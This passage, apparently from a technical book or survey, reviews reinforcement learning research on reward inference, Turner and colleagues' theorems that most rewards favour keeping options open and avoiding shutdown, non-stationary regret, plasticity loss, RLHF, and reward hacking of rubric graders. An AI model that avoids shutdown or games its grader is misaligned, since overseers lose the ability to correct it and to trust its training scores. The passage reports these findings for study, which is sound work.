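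In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) let a pretrained agent find such a reward by trial and error. The agent keeps a best estimate of z and a region around it that probably contains the true value. At each step it assumes the most favourable reward in that region and follows the policy that would maximise it. For example, if the rewards so far fit both running and jumping, it tries whichever might bring the higher reward. If the reward is lower than it assumed, it rules out part of the region and tries again.

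On standard simulated tasks, the program identified an unseen reward in a handful of episodes. It eventually matched or beat the usual regression, which had used far more labelled data. The program learns quickly because, after pretraining, it only has to find the few numbers in z. Rupf and colleagues also proved that the total shortfall over n episodes grows no faster than about d√n, where d is the length of z, so the average shortfall per episode falls towards zero. The proof assumes perfect successor features and a reward that is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) developed a similar method in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* and tried it on a grid of 81 squares.

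The agent in these experiments received a reward at every step, unlike one whose only reward comes when a peace has lasted twenty years.

Changes in the environment are a separate difficulty. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, used a grid in which each square has its own reward and the squares can be rearranged. An agent pretrained on one arrangement adapted to rewards it had never seen, but one pretrained on several failed because it learned a compromise that suited none of them. Adding a network that infers the current arrangement from recent experience restored much of the lost ability. The same addition helped a simulated humanoid imitate recorded movements in varying wind and gravity, cutting its average error from 132.7 to 121.5, compared with 117.2 for a humanoid trained without that variation. Their final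 system also trains on whatever rewards the designers can supply, and it could still adapt to rewards outside that set.

### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

An agent that does not know its reward can also prepare by reaching a state from which it could pursue many different rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized this idea mathematically, in response to a dispute about whether intelligent machines would seek power. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had suggested that they would, while critics such as Yann LeCun held that this fear projects human instincts onto machines.

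Their measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could do from a state over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the return of the best policy for R starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. A dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can move immediately to either of two states and stay there, its current state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With n such options, POWER is n/(n + 1), so each added option increases it by less, and the hundredth adds almost nothing.

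The main theorems are about how often it is optimal to keep options open. Imagine that going left leads irreversibly to outcome A, while going right lets the agent choose later between B and C. There are six ways of assigning rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these outcomes:

| A | B | C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
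| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is best in four cases out of six, and any three different numbers would give the same result. Whenever a reward favours left, swapping the values of A and B produces one that favours right. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, and certain further conditions hold, the first action is optimal for at least half of the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to states.

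The result applies naturally to shutdown, because a switched-off machine stays in one state forever. If an agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time and could settle in many other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score. The argument doesn't assume a survival instinct, so it answers well the objection that people are projecting human motives onto machines.

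### Optimal agents and trained ones

The theorems describe optimal policies, which training rarely produces, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts about a particular system. A trained policy tends to repeat what earned reward in training. If accumulating resources never increased reward during training, perhaps because the episodes were too short, the theorems give no reason to expect the policy to do it later. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies because the field is trying to bring policies closer to optimal, but they leave suboptimal policies and partially observable environments to future work.

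One can also object to counting every assignment of rewards equally, because designers don't pick rewards at random. A company might choose one of the minority of rewards that make accepting shutdown optimal. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but suspect that rewards without such bad incentives may be hard to find. The theorems can't show how hard, because that depends on how people write rewards rather than on how many of them exist.

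Even optimal agents do not always favour the action that leads to more POWER. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. The same figures arise if a north road leads to three towns and a north-east road leads to two of them, but sooner. A patient traveller who knows which town is best takes the north road only when the best town is the one that the north-east road does not reach.

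### Building a position before the aims are settled

That traveller knows the destination before setting out, as do all the agents in the theorems. Suppose instead that the traveller learns which town is best only after choosing a road. The north road is then better for anyone patient enough, because it keeps all three towns within reach. If an agent learns its reward on arriving in a state and then acts optimally, it can expect the average optimal value of that state, which is what POWER measures after rescaling. So in this model, an agent could build a strong position before its aims are settled. A government, for example, could use money, reliable intelligence and a well-run army to pursue many different aims.

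The agent still needs some idea of which aims are likely, because POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. If the distribution rewards only the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Ministers who can't agree on a policy may still agree on a list of plausible aims, and an agent could prepare for those. But if they disagreed about how likely each aim is, or how to compare success at one with success at another, they would also disagree about which positions are strong.

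An extra option never hurts in this model, because there is a single agent and its world does not react to what others think it intends. When an agent has rivals, an extra option can hurt and giving one up can help. A government that builds up its army to keep its options open may alarm a neighbour into arming too, and both may end up with less control over events. Stationing troops in an ally's border town makes it hard to stay out of a war there, which may deter an attack. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand formally when agents that seek POWER take it from others.

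To know which positions are strong, the agent must also know what each one leads to, and that takes broad experience. Jin and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly tries to reach every state it can, including disastrous ones, which is possible in a simulator but not in foreign policy. Historical records cover mostly what past leaders chose to do, so they can't replace exploration. Jeen's maze agent failed when its records left out a single direction of movement. Designers can reduce the experience an agent needs by limiting which facts a future reward may depend on. Touati and colleagues give the example of an agent that saw the whole screen but had to prepare only for rewards that depended on its position. In politics, designers would have to choose which facts could ever matter before anyone had settled on the goals.

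## Rewards that change over time

The agents in the previous section learn their reward late, but it then stays the same. A government's priorities can change while a policy is under way, and so can the effects of its actions. Researchers call tasks with such changes non-stationary. This section covers changes that come from outside the agent; those the agent causes raise separate problems.

### Regret against the best policy of the moment

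Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, divide the agent's life into T rounds, each of which may be one decision or a whole episode. In round t the agent follows a policy π and receives a noisy reward Rₜ between 0 and 1, whose average is fₜ(π). The function fₜ can differ from round to round. Dynamic regret is the total shortfall against the best policy for each round:

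dynamic regret = Σ ( fₜ* − Rₜ ), summed over t = 1, …, T

where fₜ* is the average reward of the policy that is best in round t. The older measure, static regret, compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole period. Suppose deterrence earns 1 in each of the first 500 rounds and 0 in the next 500, while conciliation does the reverse. An agent that always deters earns 500, as much as any fixed policy could, so its static regret is zero. Its dynamic regret is 500.

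If rewards could change without limit, no agent could keep its dynamic regret low. Guarantees therefore depend on the variation budget Δ, which adds up the largest change in any policy's average reward from each round to the next:

Δ = Σ max over π of | fₜ₊₁(π) − fₜ(π) |

If one policy's average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and no other policy's changes by more, that round uses 0.5 units of the budget, even if the best policy is still the same. For Markov decision processes, *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) keeps separate totals for changes in rewards and changes in transition probabilities. A new minister's priorities would count towards the reward total, and a collapsed bridge would count towards the transition total.

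### A million rounds

Wei and Luo presented an algorithm, MASTER, with a regret bound of order Δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Dividing by T gives a loss per round of about (Δ/T)^(1/3). For a million rounds, ignoring constants and smaller terms, this comes to:

| Variation budget | Best interval between restarts | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 rounds | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 rounds | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 round | 100% |

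The middle column explains the cube root. Suppose an agent discards everything it has learned every W rounds. Its estimates come from at most W noisy rewards, so noise reduces its reward by about 1/√W per round. Average rewards change by about ΔW/T during the interval, so estimates based on older data are off by about that much. Longer intervals reduce the loss from noise and increase the loss from old data, and the two are equal when W = (T/Δ)^(2/3). With a budget of a million, average rewards can change by their full range every round, so what the agent learned in one round may be worthless in the next, and the bound is no lower than the most it could lose. Running for longer doesn't help if the changes continue at the same rate, because Δ/T stays the same.

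An agent loses less reward to a few abrupt changes than to steady drift. Wei and Luo's other bound on this loss is √(LT), where L is the number of stable periods. An agent that started over at each change would lose about √(T/L) per period, or √(LT) over all L periods. With ten stable periods in a million rounds, this bound is about 0.3 per cent per round, while the budget-based bound is about 2 per cent if each of the nine changes uses one unit of the budget.

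No algorithm can improve on these rates in general, even if it knows L and Δ in advance. MASTER was important because it was supposed to achieve them without knowing either. But Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, found an error in the proof of MASTER's rates that, to their knowledge, cannot be fixed. MASTER randomly decides when to start extra copies of its learning algorithm, and the proof miscalculates the probabilities of those decisions. The budget-based rate still holds for some algorithms that know the budget, such as RestartQ-UCB, which uses the budget to schedule restarts.

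Even if the proof had been correct, MASTER's bound would have guaranteed little in practice. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, works out the constants omitted from the bound. For a million rounds, its formula puts the bound above 1.4 billion, although an agent can lose at most one million. The bound becomes informative only after about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, and MASTER's tests for change cannot detect anything in runs shorter than 1.24 billion rounds. The percentages in the table therefore show how the difficulty grows with the budget, but they are not guaranteed limits on the loss in a run of that length.

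### Restarting, forgetting and detecting

According to Nonaka and colleagues, RestartQ-UCB wastes experience because it discards everything it has learned at each restart, and it restarts on schedule even if nothing has changed. One of their remedies is to restart only when the agent should earn more by relearning than by carrying on. The agent tracks its recent reward, the reward it earned while first learning, and its best reward so far, all over periods of equal length. Suppose these are 60, 20 and 100. With n periods left, carrying on should earn 60n and restarting should earn 20 + 100(n − 1), so the agent restarts if more than two periods remain. The rule assumes that relearning would bring back the best earlier reward, which is too optimistic if the environment has simply become worse.

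Another remedy keeps the learned values and raises each by the most it could have changed, which requires knowing the variation budget. In two simulated environments, the improved restarts cut dynamic regret compared with RestartQ-UCB, by up to 74 per cent in one and 91 per cent in the other.

An agent can also forget gradually by giving older data less weight or using only the most recent rounds. The designer must choose how fast it forgets, which means guessing how fast the world will change. For abrupt changes, Wei and Luo report that gradual forgetting and restarts at fixed intervals achieve regret of L^(1/3) × T^(2/3) at best, or about 2 per cent per round in the example with ten stable periods.

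Detecting changes is harder than it sounds, because an agent that has found a good policy rarely tries the alternatives. If one of them improves, the agent's own rewards stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, showed that this cost of monitoring remains even when rewards contain little noise. (A bandit is a task with a single state, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same options.)

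DARLING, which Gerogiannis and colleagues proposed in place of MASTER, monitors for changes by having the agent act at random in some episodes. The program records the reward and next state for each combination of state, action and step during these episodes. If a statistical test detects a shift in the average of any record, the program erases the records and restarts the learner. For worlds with finitely many states, Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that the regret grows with the square root of the product of the number of changes and the number of episodes, and that no algorithm can do better apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that changes are far enough apart and occur in states the agent can reach. In their experiments, DARLING performed better than all the alternatives, including in worlds that drifted gradually.

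*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for bandits. In nine kinds of task, it beat its rivals, some of which had advance information about how much the environment would change. It tests only a small set of options, chosen so that any detectable change affects at least one of them. Both methods depend on deliberate experiments, which are cheap in online advertising but risky in diplomacy.

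### Adapting in context

A trained network can also adapt without changing its weights if it receives the recent history of states, actions and rewards as input. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on recorded histories to predict what a good learning algorithm would do next. They proved that a large enough transformer can imitate strategies that discard old information or restart, and in their experiments transformers matched or outperformed algorithms designed for changing environments. Their regret bound uses the same rates and assumptions as Wei and Luo's, so the error in that proof may affect the bound too, but not the experimental results.

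Restarting erases what the agent learned, whereas a history kept as input can become useful again. If a government returns to its priorities of two years ago, an agent with a long enough record could recognise them and act as it did then. But the agent may also rely on records that no longer apply. In their survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) point out that many evaluations test new tasks or longer histories, neither of which shows whether an agent recovers after a change. They recommend measuring recovery directly and checking what happens when part of the history is out of date.

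### Updating a plan after a small change

Even an agent that knows exactly what has changed may need a great deal of computation to revise its plan. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that has already solved a task with S states, A actions and H steps. The agent is then told that, for one action in one state, some probability has moved from one possible next state to another. It only has to maintain an approximation of the best return from the starting state.

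They proved that, in the worst case, the average time per update is almost proportional to S × A × H, the size of the whole problem. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Any much faster method would sometimes fail to distinguish a situation in which the best plan earns at least a quarter of the maximum from one in which no plan earns more than 1 per cent. Similarly, closing one mountain pass in a road network can change the best route from almost everywhere, and finding the new best routes may mean checking most of the map again. Current applications typically have an enormous number of states, so such an update would be impractical.

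Adding a new action is much easier than changing an existing one, and the time it takes depends on the number of steps and the precision required, not on the number of states. A new action can never lower the best achievable return, but changing an existing action can lower the return of every plan that relied on it.

Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting may be better than updating, but caution that worst-case results are never conclusive in deep learning. Most real changes may be easier to handle than the examples they constructed. The forward-backward method in the previous section responds quickly to a new reward because it computes only an approximation.

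### Networks that stop learning

Restarts and gradual forgetting rely on an agent being able to learn as well the tenth time as the first, but standard neural networks often can't. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each to tell apart photographs of two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. Early and late tasks were equally hard on average. Networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers. This decline in the ability to learn new tasks is called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network can no longer do old tasks.

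Dohare and colleagues then trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse after each one. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. The data still changed in that case, because the robot's behaviour affected what it experienced.

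Many units in the networks had become almost inactive, others too similar to one another, and the connection weights had grown. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few of the least useful units with new random ones. The new units' outgoing connections start at zero, so adding them doesn't initially change the network's output. In one experiment, the method replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it kept the robot learning with little or no loss of plasticity. The penalty alone also helped, but several popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser, made the problem worse.

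Researchers have since tested other remedies in reinforcement learning. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) cycled an agent 20 times through four small video games, with 15 million steps per game. PPO gradually lost the ability to learn, while a modified optimiser called AdamO preserved it. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) used simulated robots whose masses changed continuously. Agents that consolidated what they had learned over several timescales earned more reward than PPO and needed less data.

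Remedies for plasticity loss do not always combine well. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observations became noisier. But resetting parts of the network worked better alone than with layer normalisation, another common remedy. In the hardest settings, unstable value estimates were a bigger problem than plasticity loss. According to *AltNet* (2025), the underlying cause of plasticity loss is still unknown.

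In many experiments on plasticity loss, the task changes completely from one moment to the next, for example when every image gets a new random label. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended each task into the next and found that networks kept their plasticity much longer. Public opinion often shifts gradually, so an agent that follows it might have less trouble than the experiments with sudden changes suggest, but a coup or an invasion is as abrupt as the changes in those experiments.

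Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in turn and regularly tested how efficiently a copy of each model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually learned it less efficiently, although the effect was fairly small. Doubling a model's size delayed the decline by a factor of about 1.8. By extrapolation, a model with a billion parameters would begin to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The largest model tested had 314 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, so it is uncertain whether the trend holds at their scale. Three of the smaller models also declined when the languages were mixed throughout training.

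A network that adapts only in context loses no further plasticity while in use, because its weights no longer change. But it can adapt only in ways that its training prepared it for.

### Announced, hidden and hostile changes

If a government announces each change of priorities, the agent doesn't have to monitor for changes. It can restart learning when the priorities change, with a regret of about √(LT). A policy that takes the goal or the weights as an input can switch immediately if its training covered the new priorities. Papadimitriou and Peng's result still applies, since the agent in their model also knows exactly what has changed.

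When the agent has to detect a change from its rewards, DARLING's guarantee covers abrupt changes that are large enough, far enough apart and where the agent can reach them. For gradual drift, the rate in the table is guaranteed only if the designer knows the budget. Wei and Luo describe an older technique that works without knowing the budget, but its regret includes a term of order T^(3/4), which adds about 3 per cent per round over a million rounds.

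All of these methods need rewards that reflect a change of aim soon after it happens. If a cabinet decides that avoiding civilian casualties matters more than speed, but officials still score operations by speed, the agent's rewards stay the same and no statistical test will detect the change.

An adversary can make changes as large, frequent and hard to detect as its resources allow. Wei and Luo allow the worst possible sequence of rewards within a given budget, but they fix that sequence before the first round, so it can't respond to the agent. They note that earlier work on adversarial rewards usually keeps the transition probabilities fixed and bounds only static regret.

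Some guarantees hold for any sequence of losses, but they use a less demanding benchmark. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, study decisions such as how to divide a budget, where the agent learns after each round how a small adjustment would have changed its loss. The benchmark can be any sequence of decisions, and P is the total distance between consecutive decisions in it. The best achievable regret over T rounds is about √(T(1 + P)), even if the losses change completely every round. Over a million rounds with P = 99, that is an average of about 0.01 per round, ignoring constants. The guarantee is weak against a benchmark that jumps to the best decision every round. Wang and colleagues also proved that an agent can do nearly as well as the best fixed decision over every stretch of time and still have much higher regret than this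 against a changing benchmark.

An agent can also have low regret against a reactive adversary and still do badly. Suppose a rival makes a series of small demands on a government, and conceding each one is slightly better than fighting over it. A government that always concedes has no regret by this measure, because it made the best reply to every demand. Refusing the first demand might have prevented the rest, but the regret calculation holds the later demands fixed.

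## Rewards learned from human judgement

Every method so far needs a reward, whether from a designer's formula, a user's choice of goal or a score the environment returns after each action. When nobody can write the reward down, people can often still judge which of two examples of behaviour is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these comparisons into a reward. Companies use it to train chatbots, and some of the multi-objective methods described earlier also rely on it.

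### From comparisons to a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could train modern neural networks affordably. The system runs three processes at once. The agent acts, and a standard algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward predicted by a reward model. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The reward model is trained to give each step a reward that fits the answers so far. As the policy improves, it produces new behaviour for people to compare.

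The link between rewards and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards in clip A, the chance that the person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [ exp R(A) + exp R(B) ]

If A has a predicted total reward of 2 and B a total of 1, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being picked. If the person picks B, training lowers the predicted rewards in A and raises those in B. This correction is nearly three times as strong as the opposite correction made when the person picks A. Elo ratings in chess convert rating differences into chances of winning in a similar way.

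In the best-known experiment, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. The researchers could recognise a good backflip but had no formula for one, so they compared clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

Christiano and colleagues also hid the scores of standard tasks from the agent to test how well the comparisons could replace them. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real score. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

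The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the program collected all its comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the objective from the early clips, and the policy later produced behaviour that nobody had judged.

### When the answers leave the reward open

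Even unlimited data may fit several reward functions equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider this ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same policy.

Potential shaping is a harmless case. It gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

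R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives extra reward for moving to a state with a higher potential and loses that reward when it leaves. Apart from discounting, these gains and losses cancel over any path that returns to its starting state, and they don't change which policy is best in any environment.

Other ambiguities do change behaviour. Comparing clips of equal length can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step, because the constant changes both totals by the same amount. This doesn't affect the agent's behaviour if all episodes have the same length. But if an agent can decide when to end a negotiation, a large positive constant makes it prolong the talks and a large negative one makes it rush them.

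Rankings also don't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a minister always prefers peace to stalemate and stalemate to war. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 fit these answers, and so do 10, 9 and 0. A plan with a 70 per cent chance of peace and a 30 per cent chance of war is worth 7 under both, so an agent prefers it to a guaranteed stalemate under the first reward and rejects it under the second. The Bradley-Terry formula estimates the gaps from how often people's answers vary. This works only if people are less consistent when outcomes are close in value, and it can't determine the gaps for a minister whose answers never vary.

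Learning from a person's actions, instead of their comparisons, can leave it unclear what they value about the results. For example, a diplomat might offer talks to a neighbouring country that accepts half the time. The diplomat may value acceptance at 10 and refusal at 0, or may value making the offer at 5 whatever the reply. An offer is worth 5 on average under either reward, so both lead to the same behaviour. If a new government in the neighbouring country accepts 90 per cent of offers, an offer is worth 9 under the first reward but still 5 under the second. An agent that learned the wrong reward would act correctly until the acceptance rate changed. Asking the diplomat to compare an accepted offer with a refused one would show which reward is right.

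### Telling goals from mistakes

People also make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that you cannot tell mistakes from goals by behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. Even if you knew how someone would act in every situation, any reward function would fit, given a suitable planner. For example, a chess champion's games fit a player who wants to lose and is extraordinarily bad at losing just as well as they fit one who wants to win and plays brilliantly.

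Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to work out what someone wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Describing the champion as someone who wants to lose takes hardly any more code than describing them as someone who wants to win, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and follows fixed rules, are even simpler than the sensible one. The argument is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.

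An algorithm that learns rewards from human judgement needs assumptions about how people's choices relate to their goals. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often make the same ones. RLHF assumes that a person comparing two clips usually picks the better one, which is reasonable when the clips show attempts at a backflip.

The ambiguity matters when an agent is supposed to do better than the people it learns from. It doesn't affect an agent that only has to copy them, because all the explanations predict the same behaviour. If a government turned down a peace offer, it may have valued the disputed land more than peace, or wanted peace and misjudged the offer. A program that assumes leaders plan well will infer that the land mattered more, and pursue land. Learning from comparisons has the same weakness. If ministers consistently underrate policies that take a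 long time to work, the reward model will treat their impatience as a goal, and more answers from the same ministers will make it more confident in that error.

### Overoptimisation

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary behaviour and still fail when a policy is heavily optimised to score well on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this failure. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written requests, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

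They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original. The gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

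The coefficient α reflects the early benefit, and β reflects the damage from errors in the smaller model. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Beyond that point, the smaller model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse. The best-of-n formula came from tests with up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

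Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise in the smaller model's score would not produce such a peak. Choosing answers with higher scores would always raise the gold score, though by less than the smaller model's score rose. The decline shows that some of the errors are systematic, so optimisation can find answers that the smaller model scores too highly. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. Penalising distance from the original policy, a common precaution, worked no better than stopping early.

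Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of feedback. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, they found that the gain grows roughly as

√( min{ log M, K } )

A thousand comparisons therefore help a lot, but increasing the number to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The formula also implies that a policy's distance from its starting point should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

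Aouad and colleagues derived this law from a simple model that draws the quality of each possible answer independently from a bell curve. They tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, though, a formula with log M instead of the square root of log M fitted almost as well. They did not use human judges or train a policy, and they fixed the pairs to compare in advance. The law therefore does not cover Christiano and colleagues' system, which keeps collecting human judgements of new behaviour.

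### Rewards from written criteria

Developers can train a model on mathematics or code with a verifiable reward, which comes from a reliable automatic check such as a set of tests. Medical advice and creative writing have no such check, so developers increasingly use rubric rewards, in which a language model grades each answer against written criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational assessment. The criteria may be broad qualities marked on a scale or narrow yes-or-no questions, and they may apply to the final answer or to each step of the reasoning. Experts write some criteria, as doctors did for the medical benchmark HealthBench, and language models draft others.

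*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) uses a typical scoring rule. Each criterion has a weight, which an answer earns by including something desirable or avoiding something undesirable. The reward is the weight earned divided by the total weight. Suppose an answer about chest pain should recommend urgent care (weight 5), name the likely cause (weight 3) and avoid giving a wrong dose (weight 2). An answer that does everything except name the cause gets a reward of 7/10. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

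A weighted sum can give credit to an answer that doesn't work at all. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, where they trained a model to write small web applications. An application with invalid code scores 0, and one that fails when it runs scores 0.1. Only working applications are graded on their features, scoring between 0.2 and 1 with a deduction for each unmet criterion. The system also traces each fault to the code that probably caused it and applies more of the correction there. The trained model passed 41.25 per cent of the tests in the benchmark MiniAppBench, 14.4 percentage points more than before reinforcement learning.

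Criteria can also come from comparing two answers. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists how the two answers differ, then writes weighted criteria for those differences. It marks the first answer from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better) on each criterion, and a program outside the model calculates the weighted average. With weights of 3 and 1 and marks of 1 and −2, the average is 0.25, so the first answer wins. To save time, the system picks one answer at random from each group and compares the others with it, so 16 answers need 15 comparisons instead of 120. Automatic checks, such as for length or format, can override the result.

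The model writes all these criteria by following a set of general principles. The system improves the principles by trying many small edits and keeping those that agree best with about 2,000 human preferences. Experts can then study the system's mistakes and add principles for their own field.

### How policies exploit the criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that scores rose and fell with rubrics as Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. They trained a model on medical questions using a cheap grader, and regularly had its answers to a separate set of questions marked by a stronger grader that cost 20 times as much. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap grader's rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger grader's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

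In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in the grader to see when a model would start exploiting them. Exploitation occurred in six combinations of bias and task, starting between steps 68 and 478. It began sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. One model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training with an unaltered grader, but fell to 36.1 after training with a grader that gave a bonus for self-praise.

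A more accurate grader removes some of these failures. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model with a weak grader and another with a strong one, and checked the results with a panel of leading models from three companies. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader had just started crediting. In medicine, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. Both graders made the same kinds of error, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic.

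A second problem lay in the criteria themselves, and the strong grader did not solve it. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original's on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original's on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

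About 90 per cent of the criteria's weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this explanation rests on correlations, and that the panel consisted of models, not people. The reversal is still striking because the same judges gave both verdicts. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what an answer includes, and the trained model's score on it kept rising throughout, so a second set of criteria can miss the same problems as the first.

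### Changing the criteria during training

Varying the criteria can make them harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always work. This reduced the decline in science from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18. *RubricArmor* (2026) presents a method that instead repairs faulty criteria before training begins.

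Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, revise the whole reward system while the model trains. Every five steps, a language model studies recent answers and their scores, looks for signs of trouble and proposes several changes. It can rewrite the criteria, replace a graded scale with penalties for specific faults, or alter how the scores combine. The program tries each proposal on the same recent answers and adopts the best one only if it improves on the current system. Three other language models judged the final results:

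| Reward used in training | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed criteria for the whole task | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Fixed criteria for each request | 56.5 | 60.0 |
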